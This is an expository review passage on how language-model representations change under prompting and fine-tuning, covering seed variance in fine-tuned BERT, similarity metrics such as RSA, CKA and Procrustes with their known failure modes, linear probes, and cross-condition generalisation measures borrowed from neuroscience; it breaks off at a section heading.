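# Stability and abstraction of internal representations under prompting and fine-tuning, and what they reveal about generalisation

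## Adapting a language model, and why accuracy alone can mislead

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict how a piece of text continues by training on a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. Developers then adapt the model to a narrower job, such as judging whether a film review is favourable, by prompting or fine-tuning. Prompting puts instructions or examples into the model's input, while fine-tuning trains the model further and changes its internal numbers. Developers usually judge the result by accuracy, the share of test cases that the model gets right. But two adapted models can score the same on familiar data and behave quite differently on unfamiliar data, so researchers also study whether the internal features a model uses for a task stay the same when the wording changes, and whether those features are separate from incidental detail.

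### From text to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design described in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024). The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called a vector, for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Within a layer, components called attention heads gather information from the current position and earlier ones. Each head computes a weight for each of these positions, takes a weighted sum of their transformed vectors, and adds the result to the current vector. A feed-forward network then adds its own update, working on one position at a time. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities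 for the next token.

A model's weights are the numbers in its matrices, and they stay the same for every input. As the model processes an input, it passes vectors called hidden activations from layer to layer, and these depend on the input. From here on, a representation is the vector of activations that a model produces for an input at a given layer and token position. A model with 24 layers therefore has many representations of even a short review, so "the representation" always refers to a particular layer and position.

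### Prompting, full fine-tuning and LoRA

In few-shot prompting, the user gives the model worked examples in its input. *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (Raja and Vats, 2025) uses a typical prompt, which lists a few labelled film reviews followed by a new, unlabelled one. The label the model produces next counts as its answer. The weights don't change, so the examples can affect the answer only through the activations, as attention heads at the final position draw on earlier tokens. Researchers call this in-context learning.

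Fine-tuning instead uses the same sort of labelled examples to change the model's weights. A training procedure computes the probability that the model assigns to each correct label, adjusts the weights slightly to raise it, and repeats. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, which takes a lot of storage for a large model because each new task requires a complete new set of weights. For OpenAI's GPT-3, that is 175 billion weights per task.

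Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. It freezes each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and trains only a correction to it, so that the adapted matrix is

W = W₀ + BA,

where B has just r columns and A has just r rows. The number r is the rank of the correction, and it can be very small. A square matrix in GPT-3 that is 12,288 numbers wide has about 151 million entries; with r = 4, B and A together have 98,304. B starts at zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the pretrained one, and training can then change each matrix along only r directions. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough for GPT-3.

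They also compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on GLUE, a standard collection of English-understanding tests. On RoBERTa-base, a smaller model, LoRA averaged 87.2 and full fine-tuning 86.4. The scores are close, but full fine-tuning updated 125 million weights while LoRA trained 0.3 million. A GLUE average does not show whether the two adapted models work the same way inside, or whether they would still agree on data unlike GLUE.

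### Kinds of unfamiliar data

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, distinguish in-distribution generalisation, to new examples from the same source as the training set, from out-of-distribution generalisation, to examples from a different source. For a prompted model, the examples in the prompt take the place of the training set. Standard test sets measure only in-distribution generalisation. The term "out of distribution" is loose and covers several changes that make quite different demands on a model.

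The mildest adaptation changes only the prompt. Raja and Vats presented the same film reviews in a standard format, in a question-and-answer format, and in a format where the labels were "good" and "bad" instead of "positive" and "negative". The correct judgement for each review stayed the same.

A harder test keeps the same labels but changes the inputs. For example, a model trained on everyday sentence pairs may have to judge pairs designed to expose a weakness in how it handles grammar.

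Sometimes the categories are new as well. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) trained image networks on one set of categories and tested them on categories outside that set. A network has no output for a category it was not trained on, so researchers usually freeze the network, train a linear classifier on its internal features using the new labels, and measure that classifier's accuracy. The score therefore reflects the network's features rather than its original outputs. Networks with almost identical accuracy on the old categories differed markedly on the new ones, depending on training settings such as the learning rate.

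Finally, the training data may fit more than one rule, and the new data may be the first on which the rules give different answers. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. A model could classify every training string correctly by checking either that the numbers of opening and closing parentheses were equal or that the parentheses nested properly, because each string passed both checks or failed both. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy in distribution. On strings with equal counts but improper nesting, such as "())(", most of the models fell into two clusters, one for each rule, and a small third group used only the first symbol.

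Li and colleagues scored the new strings by the nesting rule, so a model that counted perfectly got close to 0%, even though nothing in its training data contradicted counting. Accuracy under this kind of shift always depends on someone's judgement of which rule was intended, so describing a low score as a failure to generalise depends on that judgement too.

### One hundred copies of BERT

The best-known case of equally accurate models behaving differently comes from McCoy and colleagues. They added a simple classifier to BERT, an early language model that is small by present standards, and fine-tuned the combination 100 times on the same data. Every run started from the same pretrained BERT weights and differed only in the classifier's random starting weights and the order of the training examples.

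The task was natural language inference, in which the model receives two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The training data came from MNLI, a large collection of such pairs from many genres. The shifted test set was HANS, a set of pairs on which certain shortcuts give the wrong answer. One such shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This fails for "the doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor".

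| Test | Lowest of 100 runs | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, held-out pairs | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| – subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| – extra prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| – passive sentences | 0% | 1% | 4% |

On MNLI the runs were close to interchangeable, even on individual examples. Any two runs agreed on 93.1% of the labels. Of the 9,815 held-out pairs, all 100 runs got 6,526 right and all 100 got 526 wrong. Even checking the MNLI answers one by one would have given little warning of the HANS results.

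Guessing would score 50% on HANS, so the average run did worse than chance, and even the best barely beat chance on the word-overlap category as a whole. The spread in scores therefore reflects the difference between runs that almost always followed the shortcut and runs that partly avoided it, and no run had mastered English syntax. HANS also mixes two of the shifts described above, because its sentences are new and are chosen to distinguish a syntactic rule from a word-matching rule when both fit most of MNLI.

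McCoy and colleagues conjectured that training has many end points that fit the data equally well, so small chance differences determine which one a run reaches. Later work on the same 100 models is consistent with this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites a finding by Juneja and colleagues that the runs that coped better with word overlap and the runs that relied on the shortcut lie in separate basins of the loss landscape, which are low-error regions of the space of possible weights.

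The effect also appears in newer models, though it is smaller. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes separate runs that fine-tuned a Llama model with about a billion weights on the same dataset, changing only the random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of training). The resulting harmfulness scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82.

McCoy and colleagues had also guessed that the variation might grow if pretraining were repeated too. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, tested something close to this in a small artificial world. They pretrained 278 transformers on statements about the relative positions of cities, changing only the seed, and then fine-tuned each one to compute angles between cities within the Americas or within the rest of the world. Median accuracy on new problems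 of the same kind was 0.89. On problems that combined cities from both groups, accuracy ran from 0.07 to 0.50, and only 15 of the 278 models reached 0.30. The correlation between the two accuracies was 0.51, which leaves about three quarters of the variance unexplained. The fine-tuning seed, the only thing that varied in the BERT study, mattered much less here than the pretraining seed, except for models near the borderline.

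Yang and Park then looked for the difference inside the models. They trained two poor models to match the internal activations of a good one, and their accuracy on the mixed problems after fine-tuning rose to 0.28 and 0.27. When they trained the same poor models to match the good model's outputs instead, accuracy stayed at about 0.07. This is fairly direct evidence that the difference came from something in the representation that the outputs did not reveal. They could not identify what it was, and found no measurement of a pretrained representation that reliably picked out the good models. They reproduced the transfer in two real but small language models, with 160 and 410 million weights, but whether it holds in much larger ones is unknown.

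### Stability and abstraction

Researchers looking for that missing measurement have mostly studied two properties of representations, stability and abstraction. Stability is how little the task's representation changes when something irrelevant to the task changes, such as the prompt format or the random seed. For example, if a model receives the same film review in two formats, one ending with the word "Sentiment:" and the other opening with a question about the review's sentiment, a stable representation of the task changes little between them.

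A representation is abstract to the extent that it encodes a variable, here sentiment, in the same way across conditions that differ in other respects, so that a readout learned in one condition works in another. If a simple classifier learns to tell favourable from unfavourable reviews using activations from the first format, and then succeeds on activations from the second without retraining, the encoding of sentiment is abstract with respect to format. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, similarly describe abstract representations as codes that separate the hidden structure of a task from immediate sensory detail. The next two sections give exact formulas for stability and abstraction.

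Stability and abstraction are different properties, as a toy example with two activations shows. Suppose that in one format every favourable review produces the pair (1, 0) and every unfavourable one (−1, 0), while in a second format the pairs are (1, 10) and (−1, 10). Changing the format moves each point by 10, five times the distance between a favourable and an unfavourable review, so the representation is very unstable. Yet the rule "favourable if the first number is above zero" works perfectly in both formats, so sentiment is encoded abstractly. If every review in every format instead produced (3, 3), the representation would be perfectly stable but useless for judging reviews. Real cases are less extreme, but a feature that tracks only the length of a review would also stay the same when the label words change, and it would carry no information about sentiment.

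Even when a representation encodes what a task requires, its overall shape may have little to do with that task. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied simple two-layer networks whose possible solutions they could write down exactly. For a task about where items belong in a hierarchy, they found weights that gave the correct outputs while the hidden activations, plotted as points, formed the outline of an elephant. They also showed that the same representations can support different functions, so finding the same pattern of activations in two models is not enough on its own to conclude that both compute the same function.

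An abstract feature may have little effect on a model's answers. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found attention heads that encode a relation such as "opposite of" in the same way whether the prompt is open-ended or multiple-choice. Adding the outputs of these heads to a model's activations pushed it towards the relation across formats. The effect was weaker, however, than the one they got with matching formats from a largely different set of heads, which they had selected for their effect on the model's answers. This suggests that the format-independent feature was not the main cause of those answers.

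Researchers disagree about what measurements of stability and abstraction can be used for. Zeng and Wang argue that stable and abstract features are part of the reason a model generalises. Others only want an internal measurement to predict failure, whether or not it reflects a cause. Chou and colleagues compare this to doctors using cholesterol to anticipate heart disease before they understood the biology. A third view, for which Braun and colleagues give mathematical support, is that these scores are a poor guide to how a model will behave until researchers have tested its behaviour directly and intervened on the features.

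## How to measure whether a representation stays the same

To measure stability, a researcher runs the same inputs through a model before and after a change, such as a new prompt format or a round of fine-tuning, and compares the two sets of activations. The result is usually a single similarity score. This score depends on how the researcher collected the activations and on which differences the metric ignores, and it can stay high even when the model has lost information it needs for the task.

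### Collecting matched activations

To study a change of prompt, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, ran each of 1,920 short stories through a language model twice, once after the question "What topic is this text about?" and once after "What emotion does this text express?" Each story combined one of eight emotions with one of eight topics. At every layer, they stored the vector at the last input token, where the model begins its answer. Each layer gives two tables, X and Y, with a row for each story and a column for each activation. Matching rows in X and Y belong to the same story, so any difference between them comes from the question.

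To measure how fine-tuning changes a representation, the researcher runs the same inputs through the model before and after training. Fine-tuning normally doesn't change the number or width of the layers, so the two tables of activations have the same shape. Two separately pretrained models are harder to compare, because column 5 in one needn't correspond to column 5 in the other. Most similarity scores therefore compare how the inputs are arranged relative to one another instead of matching individual columns.

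Both tables must come from the same layer. Cheng and Kriegeskorte found that two prompts differ far more in late layers than in early ones, so a score from layer 3 is weak evidence about layer 30. When models have different numbers of layers, researchers usually match layers by relative depth.

Representations are usually compared at the last token, but if one prompt format ends in a colon and another in a question mark, part of the difference reflects the punctuation. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), which compares two prompting modes of the same model, uses only the question's tokens. This works only if the instruction comes before the question, because attention heads cannot use later tokens. If the question came first, its activations would be the same in both runs, and the similarity score would be perfect whatever effect the instruction had on later tokens.

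Some researchers average the vectors over all the tokens of a text, which is called pooling, but this can dilute a change that happens at one position. Both sides of a comparison have to extract vectors in the same way and from the same inputs. If a long few-shot prompt cuts off the ends of some reviews, for example, the two sets of vectors no longer describe the same texts. Each chat model also expects its own template around the user's text. Cheng and Kriegeskorte followed each model's own format, which is harmless when comparing two prompts within a model, but differences between models then partly reflect their templates.

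### RSA, CKA and Procrustes

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) starts by computing the distance between every pair of rows in X and putting the results in a table, the dissimilarity matrix D_X. It does the same for Y. Each table is symmetric, so only the entries above the diagonal matter, and for 1,920 stories there are about 1.8 million of them. The score is Spearman's correlation ρ, which compares the ranks of the entries and not their sizes:

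RSA(X, Y) = ρ(upper triangle of D_X, upper triangle of D_Y).

A score of 1 means the pairs of inputs have the same order in both representations, from most to least alike. RSA can also compare a representation with a hypothesis. Cheng and Kriegeskorte built a third table from the task labels and correlated it with the model's table.

In RSA, the researcher chooses the distance measure. With Euclidean distance, the score stays the same under any change that keeps the distances in the same order, such as shifting every input's vector by the same amount, rotating or reflecting them all, or scaling them uniformly. Cosine distance depends only on the angle between two vectors, so changing their lengths doesn't affect it, but a common shift can. In the earlier toy example, where a new format moved every review by 10, the Euclidean distance between a favourable and an unfavourable review is 2 in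 both formats, while the cosine distance falls from 2 to 0.02. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) uses correlation distance, which first subtracts the average of each vector's own entries, so even a rotation can change it.

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) has no such option. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) brought it into the study of neural networks, although *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) notes that statisticians already knew the same formula as the RV coefficient. The researcher first centres both tables by subtracting the mean of each column, and then computes

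CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Each entry of YᵀX combines one column of Y with one column of X, and it is large when the two rise and fall together across the inputs. The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1. CKA ignores shifts, rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, but it does respond to stretching along a single axis.

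Procrustes alignment looks for the rotation or reflection Q that brings one cloud of points as close as possible to the other. After centring both tables and scaling each to a norm of 1, the researcher finds the Q that minimises ‖XQ − Y‖. The smallest squared distance is

d² = 2 − 2‖YᵀX‖\*,

where ‖·‖\* is the sum of the matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches space along its own perpendicular axes. A distance of 0 means that a rotation or reflection carries one cloud exactly onto the other, and the largest possible value is 2. Procrustes ignores the same changes as CKA.

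All three scores therefore count the shift by 10 in the toy example as no change, provided RSA uses Euclidean distance. Whether that is right depends on the purpose. To measure how far the activations moved, a researcher can compute ‖Y − X‖² / ‖X‖² on the uncentred tables, as Cheng and Kriegeskorte also did. This gives 100 in the toy example. Researchers who call a representation stable therefore need to state which changes they are not counting.

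### Four points and a label

A small example shows how poorly these scores can reflect the information required for a task. Suppose four inputs have the representations (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). The sign of the second number gives the label, positive for favourable reviews and negative for unfavourable ones. The first number represents a larger but irrelevant difference, such as length. A classifier that checks the sign of the second number gets every label right.

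Deleting the second axis collapses the points into two pairs, at 3 and −3. Each pair contains one favourable and one unfavourable review, so no classifier can get more than half the reviews right. XᵀX has 36 and 4 on its diagonal, and the only nonzero entry in YᵀY and in YᵀX is 36, so the CKA score is 36² / (√(36² + 4²) × 36), or about 0.99.

If we instead keep both axes and stretch the second one fivefold, the points become (±3, ±5). The original classifier still gets every label right. But YᵀY now has 36 and 100 on its diagonal and YᵀX has 36 and 20, so CKA is (36² + 20²) / (√(36² + 4²) × √(36² + 100²)) = 0.44.

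| | Second axis deleted | Second axis stretched fivefold |
|---|---|---|
| Best label accuracy | 50% | 100% |
| Linear CKA (1 = same) | 0.99 | 0.44 |
| RSA with Euclidean distance (1 = same) | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Squared Procrustes distance (0 = same) | 0.10 | 0.48 |

The harmless change is much larger than the one that destroys the label by all three scores. CKA shows the biggest difference between the two because it effectively squares the variance along each axis. The first axis has 9 times the variance of the second, so it gets 81 times the weight.

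*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that a high enough linear CKA guarantees a small Procrustes error and good linear prediction from one representation to the other. The reverse does not hold, because a linear map recovers the stretched points perfectly from the originals even though their CKA is not high. Good linear prediction also doesn't guarantee that the label is preserved. After the deletion, a linear map from what remains can still predict 90% of the variance in the original points, but none of the label.

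### Do real models behave like the four points?

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, 2021) ran essentially the deletion test on BERT. They split the last layer's activations into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them, and deleted components starting with those with the least variation. At each step they trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the sentiment of film reviews from the remaining components. They counted a deletion as detected once the change it caused, as measured by a similarity score, was larger than the difference between two BERT models pretrained with different seeds.

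CKA did not detect the damage until 97% of the components were gone, by which time the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Procrustes detected it at about 85%, when accuracy was 70%. PWCCA, a version of canonical correlation analysis, detected it earliest, at about 55%, when accuracy was 75%. Canonical correlation analysis is an older technique that ignores every invertible linear change, including the fivefold stretch. But PWCCA was too sensitive to the random seed. It rated the seventh layers of two BERT models with different seeds as further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model.

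Ding and colleagues then replaced the seed baseline with a more systematic test. They chose the most accurate of a set of models or layers as a reference, measured every other representation's distance from it, and checked whether a larger distance went with a larger gap in accuracy. The table gives the Spearman correlations for their language models.

| What varied | Accuracy measured by | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
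|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | Sentiment probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted components | Sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | HANS, word-overlap shortcut wrong | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Both seeds | Test with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Both seeds | Test with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The HANS row uses the 100 BERTs that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned. Ding and colleagues collected activations only on MNLI sentences, but the distances still moderately tracked accuracy on HANS. They present this as detecting out-of-distribution differences without out-of-distribution data. That overstates the result a little, because they chose the reference model by its HANS accuracy. A developer without out-of-distribution data would not know which model to measure from.

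The results in the last two rows are worse, and none of the three scores was much use there, possibly because accuracy varied less between those models than it did on HANS. Procrustes was the most consistent of the three, but its average over all the language tests was 0.58 against 0.56 for CKA, which is too small a lead to justify trusting it on its own. *ReSi* (2024) has since turned this kind of check into a larger benchmark. Some of its tests compare similarity with differences in the models' outputs, as Ding and colleagues did, while others base the expected answer on how the models were made.

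### When a low score means nothing went wrong

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, studied the reverse error, which corresponds to the stretched points. Suppose that a fraction ρ of the inputs, at most half, stays where it was and the rest all move a distance c in the same direction. They proved that as c grows, linear CKA between the old and new representations approaches

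ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖²/s × √d.

Here m is the mean of the points that did not move, s is the average squared length of all the original points, and d estimates how many directions have substantial variance. Stretching the second axis in the four-point example has the same effect as moving the favourable reviews away from the unfavourable ones. The formula gives a limit of 0.11, so a longer stretch would lower CKA from 0.44 to nearly 0.11, while the label would remain readable throughout.

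The theorem also covers a single outlier among n inputs. The first factor is then roughly 1/n, so moving one point far enough can lower the score almost to zero even though every other point is unchanged.

They confirmed this on a small image network. Moving the representations of one class of images in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes brought CKA close to zero, while a single linear classifier still sorted both the original and the moved representations with over 90% accuracy. They then retrained the network to produce chosen tables of CKA scores between its layers, including tables that formed pictures of a Christmas tree and a goblin. Accuracy fell only from 85.9% to between 85.3% and 85.7%. High scores could also mislead, because CKA rated the early layers of a properly trained network as similar to those of an untrained one, although their filters looked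 nothing alike.

Davari and colleagues acknowledge that such changes may not arise in many applications, and nobody trains a model to produce a chosen pattern of CKA scores. The case where one class moves away from the others is more worrying for work on prompting. A prompt that asks about sentiment could well push favourable and unfavourable reviews further apart. CKA between the representations under that prompt and under a neutral one would then fall because the encoding of sentiment had become clearer.

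They recommend using several measures together. This helps when the measures have different weaknesses, but in the four-point example RSA, CKA and Procrustes all fail in the same way. A probe trained on the original activations and tested on the changed ones would have revealed the error.

Other remedies address the influence of a few high-variance directions. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) removes the leading principal components before computing RSA, to test whether they account for the score. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* proposes one version of RSA that separates agreement among near neighbours from agreement about the overall layout, and another that tests which properties of the inputs produce the agreement. *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (2025) modifies CKA on the assumption that activations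 lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the full activation space.

### Too few inputs for too many activations

CKA is also statistically biased. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared a table of random numbers with unrelated random tables of increasing width. The correct similarity was always zero, but ordinary CKA rose steeply as the number of columns outgrew the number of rows.

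Two unrelated random tables, each with N rows (inputs) and P columns (the model's width), have a CKA score of approximately P/(P + N + 1). For a width of 4,096, which is common in models with around eight billion weights, the formula gives 0.89 with 500 inputs and 0.29 with 10,000. Real activations vary along far fewer directions than they have columns, so the inflation should be smaller in practice. Even so, a CKA of 0.9 from a few hundred prompts isn't much evidence that a representation stayed the same.

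CKA can be computed by comparing two tables of inner products between inputs, one for each representation. The diagonal of each table holds every input's product with itself, which is always positive. When the representations are random and have many dimensions, the diagonal entries are much larger than the others, so the two tables look alike and CKA is high whatever the inputs were.

Several corrections remove the diagonal's influence. Debiased CKA replaces the centring step with an unbiased version and can range from −1 to 1, and a modified RV coefficient subtracts the diagonal. Both stayed near zero on the random tables. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) uses an estimator with a zeroed diagonal that works on small batches, so a computer doesn't need to hold all the activations in memory.

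Murphy and colleagues also recommend shuffling the rows of one table, so that the inputs no longer match, and computing the score again as a control, which takes a few lines of code. They tested this by comparing brain scans of people looking at 720 images with the activations of two image networks. Ordinary CKA was only slightly higher for the correct pairing than for the shuffled one, so most of the apparent similarity had nothing to do with the images. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled scans and slightly positive for the correctly matched ones.

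Using more inputs also helps, until the similarity score stabilises. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that most versions of CKA stabilised at about 10,000 images, although one that gives more weight to close neighbours needed 30,000.

### Fitting the change itself

A single score cannot show whether a representation has shifted or stretched, so Cheng and Kriegeskorte fit explicit maps from X to Y, using the same map for every input. They use five kinds of map, from least to most flexible, and each includes the previous one as a special case.

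| Map | New position of a row x | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | x + b | One shift for all inputs |
| Rotation with uniform scaling | b + c(x − a)Q | A rotation or reflection Q and one scale factor c |
| Axis-wise scaling | b + (x − a)QD | A separate scale factor for each rotated axis |
| Affine | b + (x − a)M | Any linear mixing of the dimensions |
| Nonlinear | b + g(x − a) | A small neural network g |

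They fit each map on four fifths of the inputs and test it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every fifth has been used for testing. The translation is the difference between the two mean vectors. They fit the rotation with Procrustes, the scale of each axis with least squares, and the affine map with ridge regression, a linear fit that penalises large coefficients.

To score a map, let E₀ be the squared distance between X and Y on the held-out inputs when nothing is done, and E_k the squared distance left after applying map k. The map explains

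R²_k = (E₀ − E_k) / E₀,

and its own contribution is R²_k − R²_(k−1), the amount it adds to the next simplest map. If translation explains 60% of the change and rotation with scaling explains 70%, rotation with scaling gets credit for 10 points. The credit can be negative, because a more flexible map may fit the training inputs too closely and do worse on new ones.

On the stretched four-point example, translation explains none of the change, rotation with uniform scaling explains 10%, and axis-wise scaling explains the other 90% (ignoring the held-out step, which makes no sense with four points). This describes the change better than a CKA of 0.44 because it identifies a stretch along an axis. But deleting the axis gives the same profile of 0%, 10% and 90%. Only the fitted scale factor for the second axis differs, at 5 for the stretch and 0 for the deletion. The profile shows the kind of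 change, but a researcher still has to check whether the representation still encodes the label.

The amount of data also affects how much the more flexible maps appear to add. With 1,920 stories, each fit uses 1,536, while an affine map for activations 4,096 wide has almost 17 million entries in M. If the affine map adds little, the reason could as easily be too few stories as an absence of linear mixing. Cheng and Kriegeskorte similarly treat the nonlinear map's score as a lower bound, because a larger network might explain more.

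Their method has two advantages over the similarity scores. First, it records translation, which accounted for the largest share of the change in their experiments. CKA and Procrustes miss translation because centring removes it. Second, the map can be tested by its effect on the model's answers. They run the model on new inputs under the first prompt, replace the activations at one layer with their mapped versions, and check whether the model answers as it would under the second prompt. For comparison, they insert the real activations from the second prompt at the same place, which sets a ceiling on what any map could achieve there.

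### Choosing what to compare

No metric corrects for a poor choice of inputs. In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) measured how much that choice matters in a case where they knew the right answer. Phoneticians can place vowels on a plane using two resonances of the vocal tract, which gives an independent map of which vowels are close together. Khaous and Wisniewski scored 27 representations of speech by how well they reproduced this map in fifteen languages.

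RSA, CKA and Procrustes ranked the 27 representations almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. Much of that agreement came from easy controls, such as telling trained networks from untrained ones. Without these controls, the correlations were 0.78 to 0.91, and the lowest for English alone was 0.64.

The choice of vowels had a larger effect on the scores themselves. In English, pretrained speech models scored 0.05 higher in RSA than simple features of the sound. When two analysts each picked five vowel categories at random, their estimates of this advantage differed by 0.15 on average. Using more categories did not change the estimated advantage, but with only five, even the ranking of the models became unreliable.

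These magnitudes apply to vowels, and part of the effect comes from grouping many recordings into one category, which most studies of prompting don't do. But every study has to decide which inputs to include. For instance, a researcher who leaves out the reviews that a model misjudged may remove the cases where the representation changed.

Khaous and Wisniewski recommend reporting exactly which categories were compared and the rule for including inputs, then repeating the analysis with different settings of that rule. They tried checking the excluded inputs to predict whether a rule would distort the result, but this failed. They also recommend comparing models at matching relative depths. When they let every model use its best layer, the deep models had many more chances at a high score than the single-layer baselines, which accounted for 46% of the reported difference between them.

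## How to measure whether a representation is abstract

To find out how a representation encodes a particular variable, such as the sentiment of a review, researchers train a probe for that variable and test it under new conditions. The similarity scores in the previous section cannot show this because they compare whole sets of activations. Neuroscientists developed the two standard measures, cross-condition generalisation performance (CCGP) and the parallelism score, for recordings from monkeys' brains, but the same calculations apply to a language model's activations.

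### Linear probes

A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations and checks whether the sum exceeds a threshold. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced linear probes as a tool for studying each layer of a neural network separately.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, used probes to ask whether language models represent the truth of a statement. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 32 layers, sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." and stored the vector h at the final full stop. At each layer they subtracted the average training vector μ and fitted a vector w so that

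p(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · (h − μ)))

came out high for true statements and low for false ones. Training changes only w, which has one entry for each of the 4,096 activations, and leaves the language model alone. They scored the probe by AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe gets 1, guessing gets 0.5, and a probe that ranks every pair the wrong way round gets 0.

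High probe accuracy on new examples means that a linear readout can recover the variable at that layer and position. The model may not use the variable, and part of the accuracy may come from the probe's own learning, which researchers check with control tasks. When accuracy is low, the activations may still contain the information in a form that no weighted sum can extract. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* reports that categories became steadily easier to separate linearly in deeper layers, and attributes this to the last layer, which needs linearly separable inputs. Rising probe accuracy across layers can therefore mean that a network has rearranged information it already had.

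A variable can be easy to read without being abstract. Poulis and colleagues trained truth probes on affirmative statements, and from layer 4 onwards these probes were nearly perfect on other affirmative statements. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia.", the same probes had an AUROC of about 0 in layers 4 to 10, so they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. A feature that tracked whether the city and the country belong together would produce this pattern, since "not" reverses what a match implies about truth.

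In the middle layers, the probes did transfer to negated statements. Poulis and colleagues traced the change by measuring how much of the truth-related variance lay along a direction that flips with negation and how much lay along one that doesn't. The shares were about 0.38 and 0.1 at layer 7 and equal at layer 12. After that, the direction unaffected by negation had the larger share. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) hypothesises that transfer to negated statements depends more on the language model than on the type of probe, but the layer clearly matters too. The paper counts any AUROC above 0.5 as successful transfer, which is a low bar.

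### Holding out whole conditions

In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (2020), Bernardi, Benna and colleagues turned this kind of transfer test into a general measure. They recorded 1,378 neurons in three brain areas while two monkeys looked at images and either held or released a button. The rules linking images to actions and rewards switched from time to time without warning. Each trial had a context (which of the two sets of rules applied), a value (reward or no reward) and a correct action (hold or release), which gives eight conditions.

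CCGP takes five steps:

1. Choose the conditions, and collect several examples of each.
2. Split the conditions into two equal groups, for instance the four with a reward and the four without. Eight conditions allow 35 such splits, most of which correspond to no variable anyone would name.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the groups, using three conditions from each.
4. Test it on the two conditions left out. Repeat this for all 16 ways of leaving out one condition from each group, and average the accuracies.
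5. Compare the average with a null distribution, the range of scores that would arise by chance.

An ordinary probe is tested on held-out examples from the same conditions it was trained on, so it can do well by learning each condition individually. In CCGP, the test conditions are new, so to do well the probe has to rely on something they share with the training conditions.

The null distribution matters because, with only a few conditions, a random arrangement can have a CCGP well above 50% by chance. Bernardi and colleagues simulated random arrangements by moving each condition's cloud of points to a random location, keeping the overall spread the same and reordering the neurons separately within each cloud. An ordinary classifier can usually still tell the conditions apart afterwards, so a CCGP above the null range is evidence about how the conditions are arranged.

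Zeng and Wang used the same 35 splits and 16 hold-outs on language models doing a text version of the monkeys' task. For their null, they reordered the activation dimensions independently for each condition, which destroys any direction the conditions share. They kept only trials the model answered correctly, so their scores describe the representation when the model succeeds.

The monkey recordings show that a variable can be decoded accurately without being represented abstractly. Just after an image appeared, an ordinary classifier could read the context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but CCGP was at chance. In the anterior cingulate cortex, before the neurons responded to the image, ordinary accuracy was also about 90%, and CCGP was about 80%. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* describes a similar separation over time.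 As monkeys learned a task, ordinary decoding of an object's shape did not change, but a decoder trained on one set of stimuli transferred better to another.

Bernardi and colleagues also found that CCGP for context was 0.07 to 0.11 lower on trials where the monkeys made mistakes. Ordinary decoding fell by 0.05 to 0.07 on the same trials, but this difference was not significant. The decoding estimates were about three times as uncertain as those for CCGP, so the recordings do not rule out a similar link between ordinary decoding and mistakes.

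### The parallelism score

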